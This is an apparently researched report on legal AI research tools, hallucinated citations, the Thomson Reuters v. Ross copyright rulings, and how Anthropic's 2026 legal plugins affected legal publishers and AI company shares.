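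A citation history, or citator, shows what later courts have done with a case. Westlaw's is called KeyCite and LexisNexis's Shepard's. The judgment itself doesn't contain this information, so the text of *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion ruling, is the same today as it was before the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. Any model can report that *Roe* was overruled, but few people have heard of most overruled cases, and a later court may reject a case on one point and leave the rest standing. To build a citator, someone has to read every new judgment and record whether it follows, limits or rejects each earlier case it mentions. Mistakes are hard to spot because a case that is missing a warning looks the same as one that doesn't need one.

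Commentary, such as the Practical Law guides, explains how lawyers work in practice, for example which documents a company needs to issue shares. Much of this knowledge comes from experience and does not appear in any judgment. A model may have learned some of it from law firms' websites, but users cannot find out from the model who checked the advice or when.

### How accurate is AI legal research?

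When a language model answers from memory, it can make up a case name and volume number that look exactly like a real citation. Research tools reduce this risk through retrieval. The software searches a collection of legal documents and gives the most relevant passages to the model, which writes an answer that cites them.

The best-known test of these tools, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), is now out of date. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put more than 200 legal questions to the publishers' products and to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. GPT-4, which had no legal database, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, Westlaw's AI research tool on 33%, and Lexis+ AI on 17%.

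A database clearly helped, but it helped some tools more than others. Westlaw and LexisNexis have similar collections, yet Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool only 42%. The software around the content made a large difference, which fits the sceptics' argument better than the publishers'. All these products have changed a great deal since, so the percentages don't show how accurate they are today.

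*AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment in which 127 law students did six legal tasks with Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or with no AI. Vincent AI retrieves documents from the library of its owner, vLex, while o1-preview had no such source. Both tools made the students faster and improved most of their work. The students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis but introduced some invented material. Those who used Vincent AI made about as few such errors as those with no AI. This is good evidence that a library helps prevent invented material, but the tools also differed in other ways, so the library may not explain the whole gap.

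Vals AI published a study of legal research in October 2025 that is less favourable to the publishers. Vals put about 200 questions to ChatGPT, three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and lawyers. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT matched the specialist products on accuracy, at about 80%, but they scored higher on the quality of their sources, averaging 76% to ChatGPT's 70%.

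Six points is a small gain from having a legal database, at least on the kind of questions Vals AI asked. The three specialist products came from start-ups that had assembled collections of court decisions without Westlaw's headnotes. The study shows that a company can build a competitive research tool without content from Westlaw or LexisNexis. It did not test either product, so it doesn't measure how much more accurate that content would have made the answers.

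A lawyer may still have good reason to pay for the six-point advantage. Someone filing a brief has to cite the right authority as well as reach the right answer, and an answer with a weak source takes longer to check. The advantage is therefore worth most to litigators and least to in-house lawyers who only want to know whether a clause is likely to be enforceable.

### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material in filings. By November 2025 it contained more than 500 cases from around the world. Charlotin told reporters that autumn that the rate had risen from about two cases a week to two or three a day.

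The database counts only the cases in which a judge noticed the problem and wrote about it, so the true number of such filings is higher. It cannot show whether the error rate is rising, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers now prepare with AI. Many of the cases involve people without a lawyer, who are unlikely to subscribe to Westlaw.

Publishers use such cases to argue for their products, but a subscription does not prevent the problem. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case, lawyers from two large firms filed a brief in 2025 in which about nine of the 27 citations were wrong and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. One of the lawyers used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to prepare an outline, which colleagues put into the brief without checking. Michael Wilner, the retired judge overseeing that part of the case, ordered the firms to pay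 about $31,000. The record did not establish which of the three tools invented the cases.

Fear of invented cases is also a poor reason to pay for proprietary content, because anyone can check whether a case exists against a free list. The Free Law Project, an American charity, has offered a tool that does this since 2024. It is harder to catch real cases that a later court has overruled or that do not support the point. A citator helps identify overruled cases, but someone has to read a case to check whether it supports the point.

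### How Ross Intelligence used Westlaw's headnotes

The most important test of what publishers own is the lawsuit against Ross Intelligence, a company that closed five years before Anthropic released its plugin. Ross grew out of a competition in which three University of Toronto computer science students used IBM's Watson to answer legal questions. As Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves explained in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), the company's search engine took a question in plain language and returned relevant passages from about ten million court opinions. It did not write its own answers.

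To train the search engine, Ross needed examples of questions matched with good and bad answers. Thomson Reuters refused to license its content for this. Ross then hired LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 training memos with the help of a subcontractor. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant.

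The writers based the questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes. For the "great" answer, they most often chose the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross therefore gained from both the editors' summaries and their decisions about which passage each one summarised.

Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. It ran advertisements comparing the two services, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross shut its platform in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

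### The 2025 ruling

Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, decided in 2023 that a jury should settle most of the case. He changed his mind on 11 February 2025. Levi, Feirman and colleagues (2025) called the reversal unexpected in *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case*.

Bibas began with 2,830 headnotes that Ross's own expert had picked out because the matching memo questions closely resembled them and differed from the underlying opinions. He compared the texts one by one and found the copying of 2,243 headnotes so clear that no reasonable juror could disagree. According to the ABA Journal, the case involved 21,787 headnotes in all, so he decided only about a tenth of them and left the rest for trial.

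Bibas also rejected Ross's defence of fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission. He pointed out that the case concerned a more traditional form of AI than the generative models that write text, a limit the law firm Jenner & Block later stressed.

### The 2026 appeal

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling, becoming the first American appeals court to decide whether training AI on copyrighted work was fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves, writing for three judges, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and addressed two questions.

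The first question was whether headnotes are original enough for copyright, which requires only a small amount of creativity. Ross argued that they were too close to the opinions, which nobody owns. The court disagreed because the editors had to choose which point of law to cover, which facts to include and how to state them briefly. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's finding that these choices showed "the requisite minimal 'creative spark'".

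Critics think this gives publishers too much protection. Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself, and under the merger doctrine it does not protect an expression if there are very few ways to put the idea. A headnote has to state a rule of law accurately in a sentence or two, which leaves little choice of words. Dave Hansen wrote in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges had applied the merger doctrine wrongly. The objection is strongest for short headnotes on settled rules and weaker for headnotes that condense several pages of reasoning, because two good editors would probably write those differently.

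The second question was fair use, which American courts decide by weighing four factors. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) covers the court's findings on each.

| Factor | What the court found | Side it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the copying | Ross and Westlaw both used headnotes to help people find law | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Thomson Reuters had published the headnotes, and they were largely factual | Ross, slightly |
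| Amount copied | Ross took more than it needed | Thomson Reuters |
| Effect on the market | Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw | Thomson Reuters |

Most of the argument was about the purpose of the use. Ross pointed out that its customers never saw the headnotes, because it used them only in training. The court accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, but it considered what the training was for and found the use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross compared itself to Google Books, which lawfully scanned whole libraries. The court replied that Google's search tool served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books.

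Ross also relied on cases that let programmers copy software when they had to, for instance to make two programs work together. The court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Ross did not have to copy anything, since it could have written its questions from the ten million opinions.

Ross said it took only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That is about 22,400, so the figure must include all the headnotes in dispute. The 2,243 covered by the ruling are 0.008%. The court thought the percentage mattered little because each headnote is a complete work.

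### What the ruling protects

The ruling stops a competitor from using Westlaw's headnotes without permission to train a substitute for Westlaw. It binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, but courts elsewhere can decide differently. The rest of the case still has to go back to the trial court.

How far the ruling reaches beyond search engines is disputed. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's AI was not generative and would not create any new expression. But copyright lawyers in Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* expected the reasoning to come up almost immediately in other AI lawsuits. Kevin Madigan (2026) sided with copyright owners in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

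The maker of a general model such as Claude could argue that it trains on many kinds of text for thousands of purposes, few of which compete with any one source. That argument would be much weaker for a company that trained a legal research assistant on headnotes, because it would be doing what Ross did, only with a newer kind of model.

Publishers cannot use the ruling to stop anyone from reading the opinions or restating the rule of law that a headnote describes. The court did not decide whether a headnote that repeats a judge's exact words can be copyrighted, because none of the 2,243 headnotes did that. It also did not decide whether the Key Number System is original, because Ross had not contested that in its written arguments.

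This matters more now than when Ross was training its search engine. Ross used headnotes because they were an easy way to frame questions, but a current model can write questions or summaries directly from the opinions. Writing 28 million summaries of 800 characters each from ten million opinions might cost roughly $78,000. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text of about four characters. If an average opinion is 5,000 tokens long, and a model costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, reading the opinions would cost $50,000 and writing the summaries would cost $28,000.

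Checking the summaries would cost far more, and Thomson Reuters has already paid its editors for that work. If one in a hundred were wrong, the collection of 28 million would contain 280,000 faulty summaries, and nobody would know which ones. A lawyer who spent five minutes on each summary would need about 2.3 million hours, or roughly 1,300 working years, to check them all.

A rival might not need to match it, though. When a lawyer asks a question, its assistant could find the relevant opinions, read them in full and summarise only those, so the lawyer would check a handful of cases instead of millions. Editors' summaries save a machine much less reading than they saved lawyers when only people could read opinions. On this reasoning, headnotes are likely to lose value faster than citators, which record how thousands of separate judgments bear on one another.

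Contracts give the publishers a second kind of protection. Subscribers accept terms of use, and Thomson Reuters also sued Ross for interfering with its contracts. According to Brinsa, the court described how Ross tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login after learning that this broke the terms, and how one employee used a student account. Contracts can cover material that copyright does not, but they bind only people who have agreed to them, so they don't stop a rival from collecting opinions from the courts.

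The cost of a lawsuit can also deter competitors. Ross closed four years before any court ruled against it. That cost would be much less of a deterrent to a company as well funded as Anthropic.

Private text can lose some of its protection when it becomes part of the law. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that nobody could hold copyright in the official notes to Georgia's statutes, because LexisNexis had written them for the state legislature. Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) reports that in April the Third Circuit sided with an online research platform that had copied privately written building codes, finding that its fair use defence would probably succeed. Commentary that a publisher writes for its own subscribers does not lose protection in this way.

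### The Casetext lawsuit

Thomson Reuters has also dealt with a competitor, Casetext, by buying it. Casetext was an American start-up that sold legal research at lower prices than Westlaw and had built its own citator, SmartCite. It then developed CoCounsel, an AI assistant that ran on GPT-4 at the time of the purchase. Thomson Reuters (2023) listed CoCounsel among Casetext's key products when the purchase went through in August 2023. Thomson Reuters kept CoCounsel and later closed Casetext's research service.

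Law360's *Thomson Reuters Hit With Antitrust Case Over 'Killer' AI Deal* reported in October 2026 that a Californian law firm was suing Thomson Reuters over its $650 million purchase of Casetext. The firm alleges that Thomson Reuters bought Casetext and then shut it down to get rid of a growing competitor, which economists call a killer acquisition. These are allegations, and the survival of Casetext's assistant, CoCounsel, supports a different explanation, that Thomson Reuters mainly wanted the assistant. Both could be true, since a company can want a rival's technology and also want to eliminate the rival.

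Ross earlier brought a competition claim against Thomson Reuters, accusing it of forcing customers who wanted Westlaw's collection of public law to buy its search tool as well. *Ross Antitrust Claims Over Westlaw Dismissed* reports that a federal judge dismissed the claim for lack of evidence. That ruling is little help in predicting the outcome of the new case, which concerns a purchase rather than the way Thomson Reuters sells its products.

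Casetext, a small company, built a research service and a citator good enough to win paying customers. Whatever the court decides, that suggests a company can compete without a century of headnotes. Thomson Reuters would have had less reason to pay $650 million for Casetext if content alone had kept rivals out, unless it was paying only for the software.

In June 2025 Clio, which sells software for running law firms, agreed to buy vLex for $1 billion, a larger deal that can support either side. The price was high for a company whose main asset is a legal library, so at least one well-informed buyer did not think content had become cheap. But the deal also showed that a software company can buy its own large library instead of depending on Westlaw or LexisNexis.

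### Credit files, market prices and textbooks

The argument about legal content does not fully apply to the other companies whose shares fell. Experian's credit files are better protected than headnotes, even though American copyright does not cover plain facts. Lenders send Experian records of their customers' debts and payments, and the law restricts who may see those records. A model cannot determine from public text or by reasoning whether a particular person missed a loan payment last month. A competitor would need lenders to share their records, and better AI would do little to persuade them.

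LSEG is in a similar position with current market prices. It produces some by running an exchange and collects others under contract. Traders pay to receive them immediately, so an hour-old price that a model found on a website would be of little use. Old prices and published company accounts are easier to get elsewhere. The screens and software bankers use to read the data are even more exposed, because an assistant could do the same job with data from any supplier.

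Pearson's textbooks have the weakest protection of the three. Copyright stops a rival from reprinting a chapter on photosynthesis, but any leading model can explain the subject, answer a student's questions and set exercises. Chegg, an American company that sold students millions of written answers to homework questions, owned its content too. In May 2023 it told investors that ChatGPT was hurting its ability to attract new customers, and its shares lost almost half their value in a day. Pearson also sets examinations and awards qualifications. These are much safer because students pay for them to gain recognition from universities and employers, which a model cannot offer.

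## Does Anthropic compete with the legal publishers or supply them?

Anthropic does both. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis use its technology in their products, and Anthropic also sells Claude directly to the law firms and legal departments that buy those products. The publishers have kept control of their content since February, but Anthropic has become a much stronger competitor in the software built around that content.

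### The layers of a legal AI product

Suppose a lawyer asks CoCounsel whether an employer can stop a former employee from joining a competitor. A language model interprets the question and writes the answer. It draws on content, in this case court decisions and Practical Law guides. Workflow software runs the searches, checks the citations and puts the result into a memo. The last layer is the customer relationship, which covers the subscription, the support line and the lawyer's habit of opening CoCounsel first.

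| Layer | Who mostly held it before February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Content | Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis, Wolters Kluwer, smaller libraries such as vLex |
| Workflow | The publishers, start-ups such as Harvey and Legora, makers of contract software |
| Customer relationship | Mostly the same companies as workflow |

Thomson Reuters owned three of the four layers and rented the fourth, the model. In Canada, its CoCounsel assistant ran on several models, including custom ones from OpenAI, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Anthropic legal tool jolts share price of global legal data leaders*. LexisNexis had worked with Anthropic since at least 2023, when the two companies adapted early models for legal use. Harvey took money from OpenAI but also used Claude. Legora, Harvey's closest rival, had switched from OpenAI to Anthropic, according to the title of a podcast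 interview with its chief executive, 20VC's *From Only OpenAI to Die-Hard Anthropic* (2026). The episode came out four days before the legal plugin.

A law firm that switched from its legal publisher would lose the publisher's customer support, which has little to do with AI. Thomson Reuters has told investors that a customer puzzled by a CoCounsel result can call an experienced attorney at any hour, who can see what the customer asked.

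### Could vendors count on a neutral supplier?

Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer and journalist who covers legal technology, argued in LawNext's *Anthropic's Legal Plugin for Claude Cowork May Be the Opening Salvo* (2026) that many vendors had built their businesses on the assumption that model makers would sell to all of them without competing with any. With the legal plugin, Anthropic offered the model and the workflow together, directly to customers.

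Ambrogi saw two other advantages for Anthropic. The company released the legal plugin alongside others for sales and finance, so a contract could pass from the sales team to the lawyers without leaving Claude. Customers could also change the plugin themselves instead of waiting for a vendor to add a feature. Even so, Ambrogi thought vendors with their own data and legal expertise had the stronger position "at least for now".

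A supplier that also competes with its customers could hurt them in ways a neutral one would not, by raising the price it charges them for the model or giving new abilities to its own product first. Ambrogi did not accuse Anthropic of doing either, but a company like Legora has to plan for the possibility.

Max Junestrand, Legora's chief executive, replied on LinkedIn that a plugin is very different from a "production-grade platform" that hundreds of legal teams use together. Such a platform organises work by matter (a case or deal) and lets several lawyers share it. In February, each copy of the plugin was on one person's computer. Jenn McCarron, a former head of legal operations at Netflix, similarly told Bloomberg Law that Cowork made individual employees more productive but could not match the scale of enterprise software.

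Junestrand and McCarron, who co-founded Contracts.ai, both had products to defend. But McCarron conceded that some of the plugin's abilities were ahead of what large legal departments had. For example, other vendors already offered NDA triage, but few Fortune 500 companies used it.

Junestrand was right about the February plugin, but Anthropic could add what it lacked. Andy Wishart, chief product officer at the contract software company Agiloft, expected it to and regarded the plugin as a first version. By May, Anthropic was offering teams a shared workspace for each matter, which kept their earlier drafts and precedents.

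Damien Behan of Brodies, by contrast, told Goodman that the plugin was probably a demonstration, meant to persuade start-ups and other suppliers to build legal products with Claude. The announcements of 24 February made that explanation more plausible.

### The partnerships of 24 February

On that Tuesday Anthropic held an online event about agents for large companies and announced a long list of partners. Steve Hasker, the chief executive of Thomson Reuters, sat on the event's customer panel. The same day, LexisNexis announced that it had added Anthropic's legal plugin to Protégé, its AI assistant.

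Webull lists DocuSign, LegalZoom, FactSet and Harvey among the companies with new connectors, and LSEG among those that built plugins for customers they shared with Anthropic. FactSet also helped create a plugin, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Links AI Agent With Tools for Investment Banking, HR* (2026). Intapp, which sells software to law and accounting firms, said it would build agents that run on Claude.

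The share prices in the table come from Goodman, Reuters (2026), and *US software stocks climb as Anthropic announcement sparks relief rally* (Cherian, Shankar and Agarwal, 2026).

| Company | Arrangement | Share price, 24 February |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Built a new version of CoCounsel with Anthropic's tools | +11% |
| Intapp | Builds agents on Claude | +7.1% |
| FactSet | Connector and a joint plugin | about +6% |
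| RELX | LexisNexis adds the legal plugin to Protégé | +5.5% |
| DocuSign | Connector | +2.6% |
| LegalZoom | Connector | +2.6% |
| LSEG | Plugin for shared customers | between +0.4% and +5.3% |
| Harvey | Connector | not listed |

Harvey and LexisNexis made opposite choices about where the lawyer should work. With Harvey's connector, a lawyer stays in Claude, which sends the legal task to Harvey and shows the result in the same conversation. Winston Weinberg, Harvey's chief executive, expected most large companies to adopt Anthropic's software and called the connector "another access point to Harvey" (Legal IT Insider, *From market meltdown to strategic realignment*, 2026). Harvey gains users this way, but they may come to see themselves as Claude's customers.

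LexisNexis instead brought Anthropic's instructions into its own program, Protégé. That filled the plugin's biggest gap, because Protégé can search the LexisNexis library. Artificial Lawyer's *LexisNexis Embraces Anthropic Claude Cowork Legal Plugin* (2026) describes a lawyer checking a data protection agreement against current regulations, or a contract against a LexisNexis checklist. Greg Dickason, LexisNexis's technology chief, and Jeff Bleich, Anthropic's general counsel, wrote in *The Power of Agentic AI for Legal Work* (2026) that this kept the "center of gravity" in Protégé. Anthropic was therefore publicly endorsing a product that keeps lawyers out of Cowork.

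LexisNexis could do this easily because the plugin's licence lets anyone copy it. A publisher can add Anthropic's workflow to its library in a few weeks, but Anthropic cannot copy the library. However, LexisNexis cannot charge much extra for a workflow that every competitor can also copy. Artificial Lawyer thought the large vendors had to join in.

Thomson Reuters' gain was its biggest in one day since 2009, but Anthropic may not be the only cause. Reuters (2026), which Thomson Reuters owns, listed the company's news that CoCounsel had reached one million users as the first reason. RELX also rose that day, which suggests that the partnerships mattered to investors.

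The rebound was also smaller than it sounds. After falling 15.8% on 3 February, Thomson Reuters shares needed to rise almost 19% to recover, and RELX shares almost 17%. The S&P 500 software and services index rose 1.3% on 24 February but was still down 23% for the year.

### Claude for Legal

On 12 May Anthropic released a much larger set of legal tools, which became known as Claude for Legal, with twelve plugins and more than twenty connectors. Nine plugins cover kinds of legal work, including company takeovers, employment, intellectual property and litigation. The other three are for law students, legal clinics, and people looking for plugins written by others. Ambrogi, who had called the February plugin an opening salvo, wrote in LawNext's *Anthropic Goes All In on Legal* (2026) that this release looked "more like the main event".

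Each plugin begins with an interview. Claude asks about the team's playbook, attitude to risk and writing style, and who handles difficult questions, then uses the answers in later work. In February, teams had to write this down themselves, and many probably never did. Mark Pike, the Anthropic lawyer who leads the product, used to tell customers not to use the first plugin without customising it.

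ComplexDiscovery's *Claude for Legal arrives, and the legal AI stack gets re-segmented overnight* argued that the interview would tie customers to Claude, because a team that had spent months teaching it house rules would not want to start again elsewhere. This is plausible, but the tie may be fairly weak, because the new plugins, like the February one, consist largely of instructions that a team could give to another model. Moving them would probably be easier than moving thousands of contracts out of a specialist database.

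The connectors link Claude to the systems where law firms keep their documents and to software for searching evidence in lawsuits. One makes Westlaw content available in Claude by connecting it to CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. Claude passes a question to CoCounsel, which searches Westlaw and Practical Law, checks the cases in KeyCite and returns an answer with its sources. Anthropic did not receive a copy of the Westlaw database, so Claude can use the content only through CoCounsel.

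Claude users can also choose cheaper sources from the same list. The Free Law Project's connector searches millions of American court opinions, and Midpage offers another case-law database. With Descrybe, Claude can look up how later courts have treated a case, as KeyCite does. A lawyer working in Westlaw has to leave the program to try a competitor, but a lawyer using Claude can put the same question to both services and may find the cheaper answer good enough.

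Some law firms now deal with Anthropic directly. Freshfields, a global firm, signed a multi-year agreement in April covering legal research, contract review, drafting and due diligence, according to Global Legal Post's *Anthropic extends legal reach with launch of 12 Claude practice area plugins*. The firm is also developing agents with Anthropic that carry out legal tasks from start to finish. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Even as hallucinations show up in legal filings*, quotes Christopher Kercher, a partner at Quinn Emanuel, who built the firm's litigation software on Claude "with virtually no coding background". Anthropic chose these firms to help promote the launch, so they are unlikely to be typical, but they show that a large firm can build workflow tools without buying them from a publisher or a start-up.

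Anthropic insists it is still a partner. Pike called the launch "a better together story" in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* (2026), and pointed to the connectors as evidence. Rudy DeFelice, a consultant at Harbor who advises corporate legal teams, described Claude as moving "from backroom to front room" and thought the overlap with companies that build on it was obvious.

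Chris Audet, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, gave evidence for both views. In February, Audet, Wicks and Friedmann (2026) predicted in *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork Continues to Complement, Not Displace, Legal-Specific AI Applications* that legal departments would still need specialist software. Audet said the same in May, but added that many clients were asking whether to spend their next dollar on a general assistant or a legal one. The two kinds of product can therefore compete for the same budget even if they work well together.

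The companies also disagree about which layer matters most. Scott White, who runs Anthropic's products for large companies, told Bousquette (2026), in *Anthropic Pushes Claude Deeper Into Knowledge Work*, that Cowork was "sort of a front door for work". Joel Hron, chief technology officer at Thomson Reuters, said in a comment that ComplexDiscovery quotes that the "control point" in legal work was whether the output was accurate, drew on authoritative sources and could be defended.

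Hron's point matters more for litigation than for a routine NDA. White's view has a precedent in web search, where many publishers owned their content but came to depend on Google for readers. Legal publishers face less of that risk because they sell subscriptions and do not rely on advertising.

### Why did investors react less in May?

The May release was much bigger than the February one, but shares fell much less. Stockopedia's *European data, IT stocks lag as Anthropic move, AI concerns weigh* reports that RELX fell by as much as 2.7% and Wolters Kluwer by as much as 2.1% during trading. On 3 February they had closed down 14.4% and 13% respectively.

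Investors may have already lowered their expectations and so learned little from a second legal product. Or the partnerships may have reassured them. Thomson Reuters announced its connector on the day of the launch, and LexisNexis (2026) added the new plugins to Protégé the next day. Both explanations are reasonable and predict the same small fall, so the share prices cannot show which is right.

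Investors were still worried, though. A week or so earlier, Anthropic had released agents for financial work. Thomson Reuters shares then fell by as much as 5.1% in a day, even though the company had just reported better results than analysts expected, according to AskFuzz's *Thomson Reuters shares fall 5% despite strong Q1 results*. They had recovered more than half of that loss by the afternoon. By then investors were watching every large model maker, and European data shares also slipped when Google expanded Gemini, its rival to Claude, into legal work.

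### CoCounsel and the Thomson model

Thomson Reuters has responded by relying more on Anthropic for some things and less for others. It rebuilt CoCounsel with the Claude Agent SDK, a set of tools for making agents. Earlier assistants mostly followed steps set by programmers. The new version can plan its own work, choose which database to search and change course if a search turns up something unexpected. In May, Thomson Reuters (2026) said it expected to release this version to all customers in the summer.

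On 24 August the company launched its own language model, called Thomson. It started with Qwen 3.5, a freely available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on text from Westlaw, Practical Law, Reuters and Checkpoint, its tax research service. Hundreds of its lawyers and tax specialists wrote example answers and judged the results. Finally, the company trained the model to use its own search tools.

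Thomson Reuters (2026) put the cost at $40 million for staff and computing, spread over two years according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026). The final training run cost $450,000, excluding earlier experiments. Neither figure includes what Alibaba spent on Qwen. The $40 million is modest for Thomson Reuters, which had told investors it would spend more than $200 million on generative AI in each of 2025 and 2026.

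The company tested Thomson on legal research questions its own experts had written. It scored each answer on completeness and on whether the cited sources supported it. With only the open web to search, Thomson did no better than OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. When all three models could search Thomson Reuters' content, Thomson beat both.

If that result holds up, it strengthens the publishers' case against sceptics who think a general model can do just as well once it has access to the right library. The general models in this test had that access and still did worse than a model trained on the material. The Ross ruling also makes that advantage harder for a competitor to copy.

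But the test favoured Thomson, because Thomson Reuters wrote the questions and the marking criteria and had trained the model with the search tools. There is little independent evidence so far. Jonathan Choi, a law professor at Washington University, tried some hard corporate tax questions on Thomson, ChatGPT and Claude. All three got them right, and Choi preferred Thomson's answers, partly for their links to legal treatises. Thomson Reuters has released a small version of the model so that other researchers can test it.

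Thomson's first use is in Tabular Analysis, a CoCounsel feature that reads large numbers of documents and puts the answers in a table. This is a sensible place to start, because reading so many documents with another company's model is expensive. CoCounsel still uses outside models for other work, but Hron expects Thomson to take "a bigger and bigger share of the tokens". He is also open to licensing Thomson to law firms and companies, which would make Thomson Reuters a competitor to Anthropic as a supplier of models.

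The new model gives Thomson Reuters more bargaining power, even if Claude remains better at many tasks, because the company can move some of the work to it if Anthropic raises its prices. Thomson Reuters is now less dependent on Anthropic, but it needs someone to keep releasing good open models. It does not depend on Alibaba in particular, since it has already changed its starting model about half a dozen times.

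### Harvey and Legora

Harvey and Legora are more exposed than the publishers because they mainly sell workflow. Yet private investors were eager to back them while others were selling the publishers' shares. Investors valued Harvey at $8 billion at the start of February. Later that month it was in talks to raise $200 million at a valuation of $11 billion, according to Goodman. Legora was discussing a $400 million investment at a valuation of $5 billion to $6 billion, four months after its previous funding round.

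These investors may have expected AI to take business from the publishers and start-ups to win much of it. The start-ups' valuations are hard to compare with share prices, because a start-up negotiates its valuation with a few enthusiastic buyers and pessimists have no easy way to sell.

Legora now has more than 800 customers in over 50 countries or regions, according to Stanford Law School's *Max Junestrand*. It has shown that law firms will pay for a specialist product that runs on Claude. It is less certain that they will keep paying as Claude's own legal tools improve. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90.9% on BigLaw Bench, Harvey's own test of legal tasks. A better underlying model improves Harvey's product but also leaves less for Harvey to add. Harvey and Legora can still stand out on shared workspaces, security and support, which the test does not measure.

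After the May launch, which included a Harvey connector, Weinberg said Harvey had always expected to compete with model companies one day. "We are prepared to compete," he told Artificial Lawyer in an interview that ComplexDiscovery quotes.

### How to tell where the value is going

In a hypothetical example, a law firm pays a publisher $200 a month per lawyer for an AI assistant with a legal library, and the publisher spends $20 of this on Claude. Later the firm starts using Claude directly for drafting and pays the publisher $120 for the library alone. The publisher still has the customer and nobody has copied its content, but its monthly income per lawyer after paying for the model has fallen by a third, from $180 to $120.

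| What to watch | Value is moving to Anthropic if | Value is staying with the publishers if |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals | Customers keep the library but drop the publisher's assistant | Customers renew both, at the same price or more |
| Sources | Lawyers using Claude settle for free or cheap libraries | They still pay for Westlaw or LexisNexis |
| Cost of models | Payments to model makers take a growing share of publishers' revenue | Publishers move work to their own or cheaper models |
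| Where work starts | Lawyers open Claude first, and it chooses the source | Lawyers work mainly in CoCounsel or Protégé |

Renewals would be the best evidence, because they show what customers will pay for when they have a choice. Where lawyers start their work is weaker evidence, because a lawyer who reaches Westlaw through Claude may still pay Thomson Reuters the full price. The risk to publishers comes later, if lawyers stop noticing which library an answer came from.

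The evidence so far is mixed. Pike told Artificial Lawyer that legal teams used Cowork about three times as much as any other group. That is Anthropic's own figure, and it does not show whether those teams cancelled anything. Thomson Reuters has moved one CoCounsel feature to its own model, which is a small step in the other direction. Its accounts combine revenue from content and software, so they will not settle the question quickly.

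Anthropic could also gain a lot without taking much from the publishers. Richard Tromans, who runs Artificial Lawyer, thought the companies most at risk in February were those selling basic contract review. Most of them are private, so if Claude takes their customers, the loss won't show up in share prices.

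## Why did the shares of AI companies fall too?

Shares in the big AI companies fell mainly because investors doubted that the companies would earn back what they were spending on AI. That doubt was growing before 3 February and had little to do with the legal plugin. Investors could have this doubt and still fear that AI would hurt software companies, because a technology can ruin one group of companies without earning its sellers much profit.

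The obvious winners, Anthropic and OpenAI, were both private in February 2026, so most investors who expected Claude to beat Thomson Reuters could sell Thomson Reuters shares but could not buy Anthropic's. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion on 12 February 2026, according to the funding rounds listed in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026). Anyone who wanted to bet on AI through listed shares had to buy chip makers or large technology companies, which had other problems.

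### AI shares in the first half of February

On 3 February the large AI companies lost much less than the legal publishers did.

| Company | 3 February | By the close on Friday 13 February |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −2.8% | 4.4% below its close on 30 January |
| Microsoft | −2.9% | More than 16% below its level on 28 January |
| Amazon | −1.8% | More than 16% below its level on 28 January |
| Alphabet (Google) | −1.2% | 11% below a recent peak |
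| Meta (Facebook) | −2% to −3% | 13% below its peak after January's results |
| Oracle | −2% to −3% | Up 12% over the week |

The 3 February figures for Alphabet and Amazon come from Randewich and Dikshit (2026), *Wall Street ends sharply down as traders fret about AI disruption*. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* gives the range for Meta and Oracle, apparently for the same day. Most of the last column comes from Wittenstein and Vlastelica (2026), *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI*. They measured each company from a different starting point, so the column is not a ranking of the companies.

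Shares in Nvidia, the chip maker, fell 10%, from $191.13 at the close on 30 January to $171.88 on 5 February, according to Stock Alarm's price record. They rose 7.9% the next day and had recovered almost all of the loss by 11 February, when they closed at $190.05. By the 13th they had slipped to $182.81.

Microsoft's shares had not recovered by 13 February, when they closed at $401.32, according to Investing.com's *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT)* (2026). Much of their loss came on 29 January, the day after Microsoft published its results and the day before Anthropic released the plugin. Amazon was in its longest run of daily losses for about 20 years. Together, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had lost nearly $1.5 trillion in market value, according to Wittenstein and Vlastelica.

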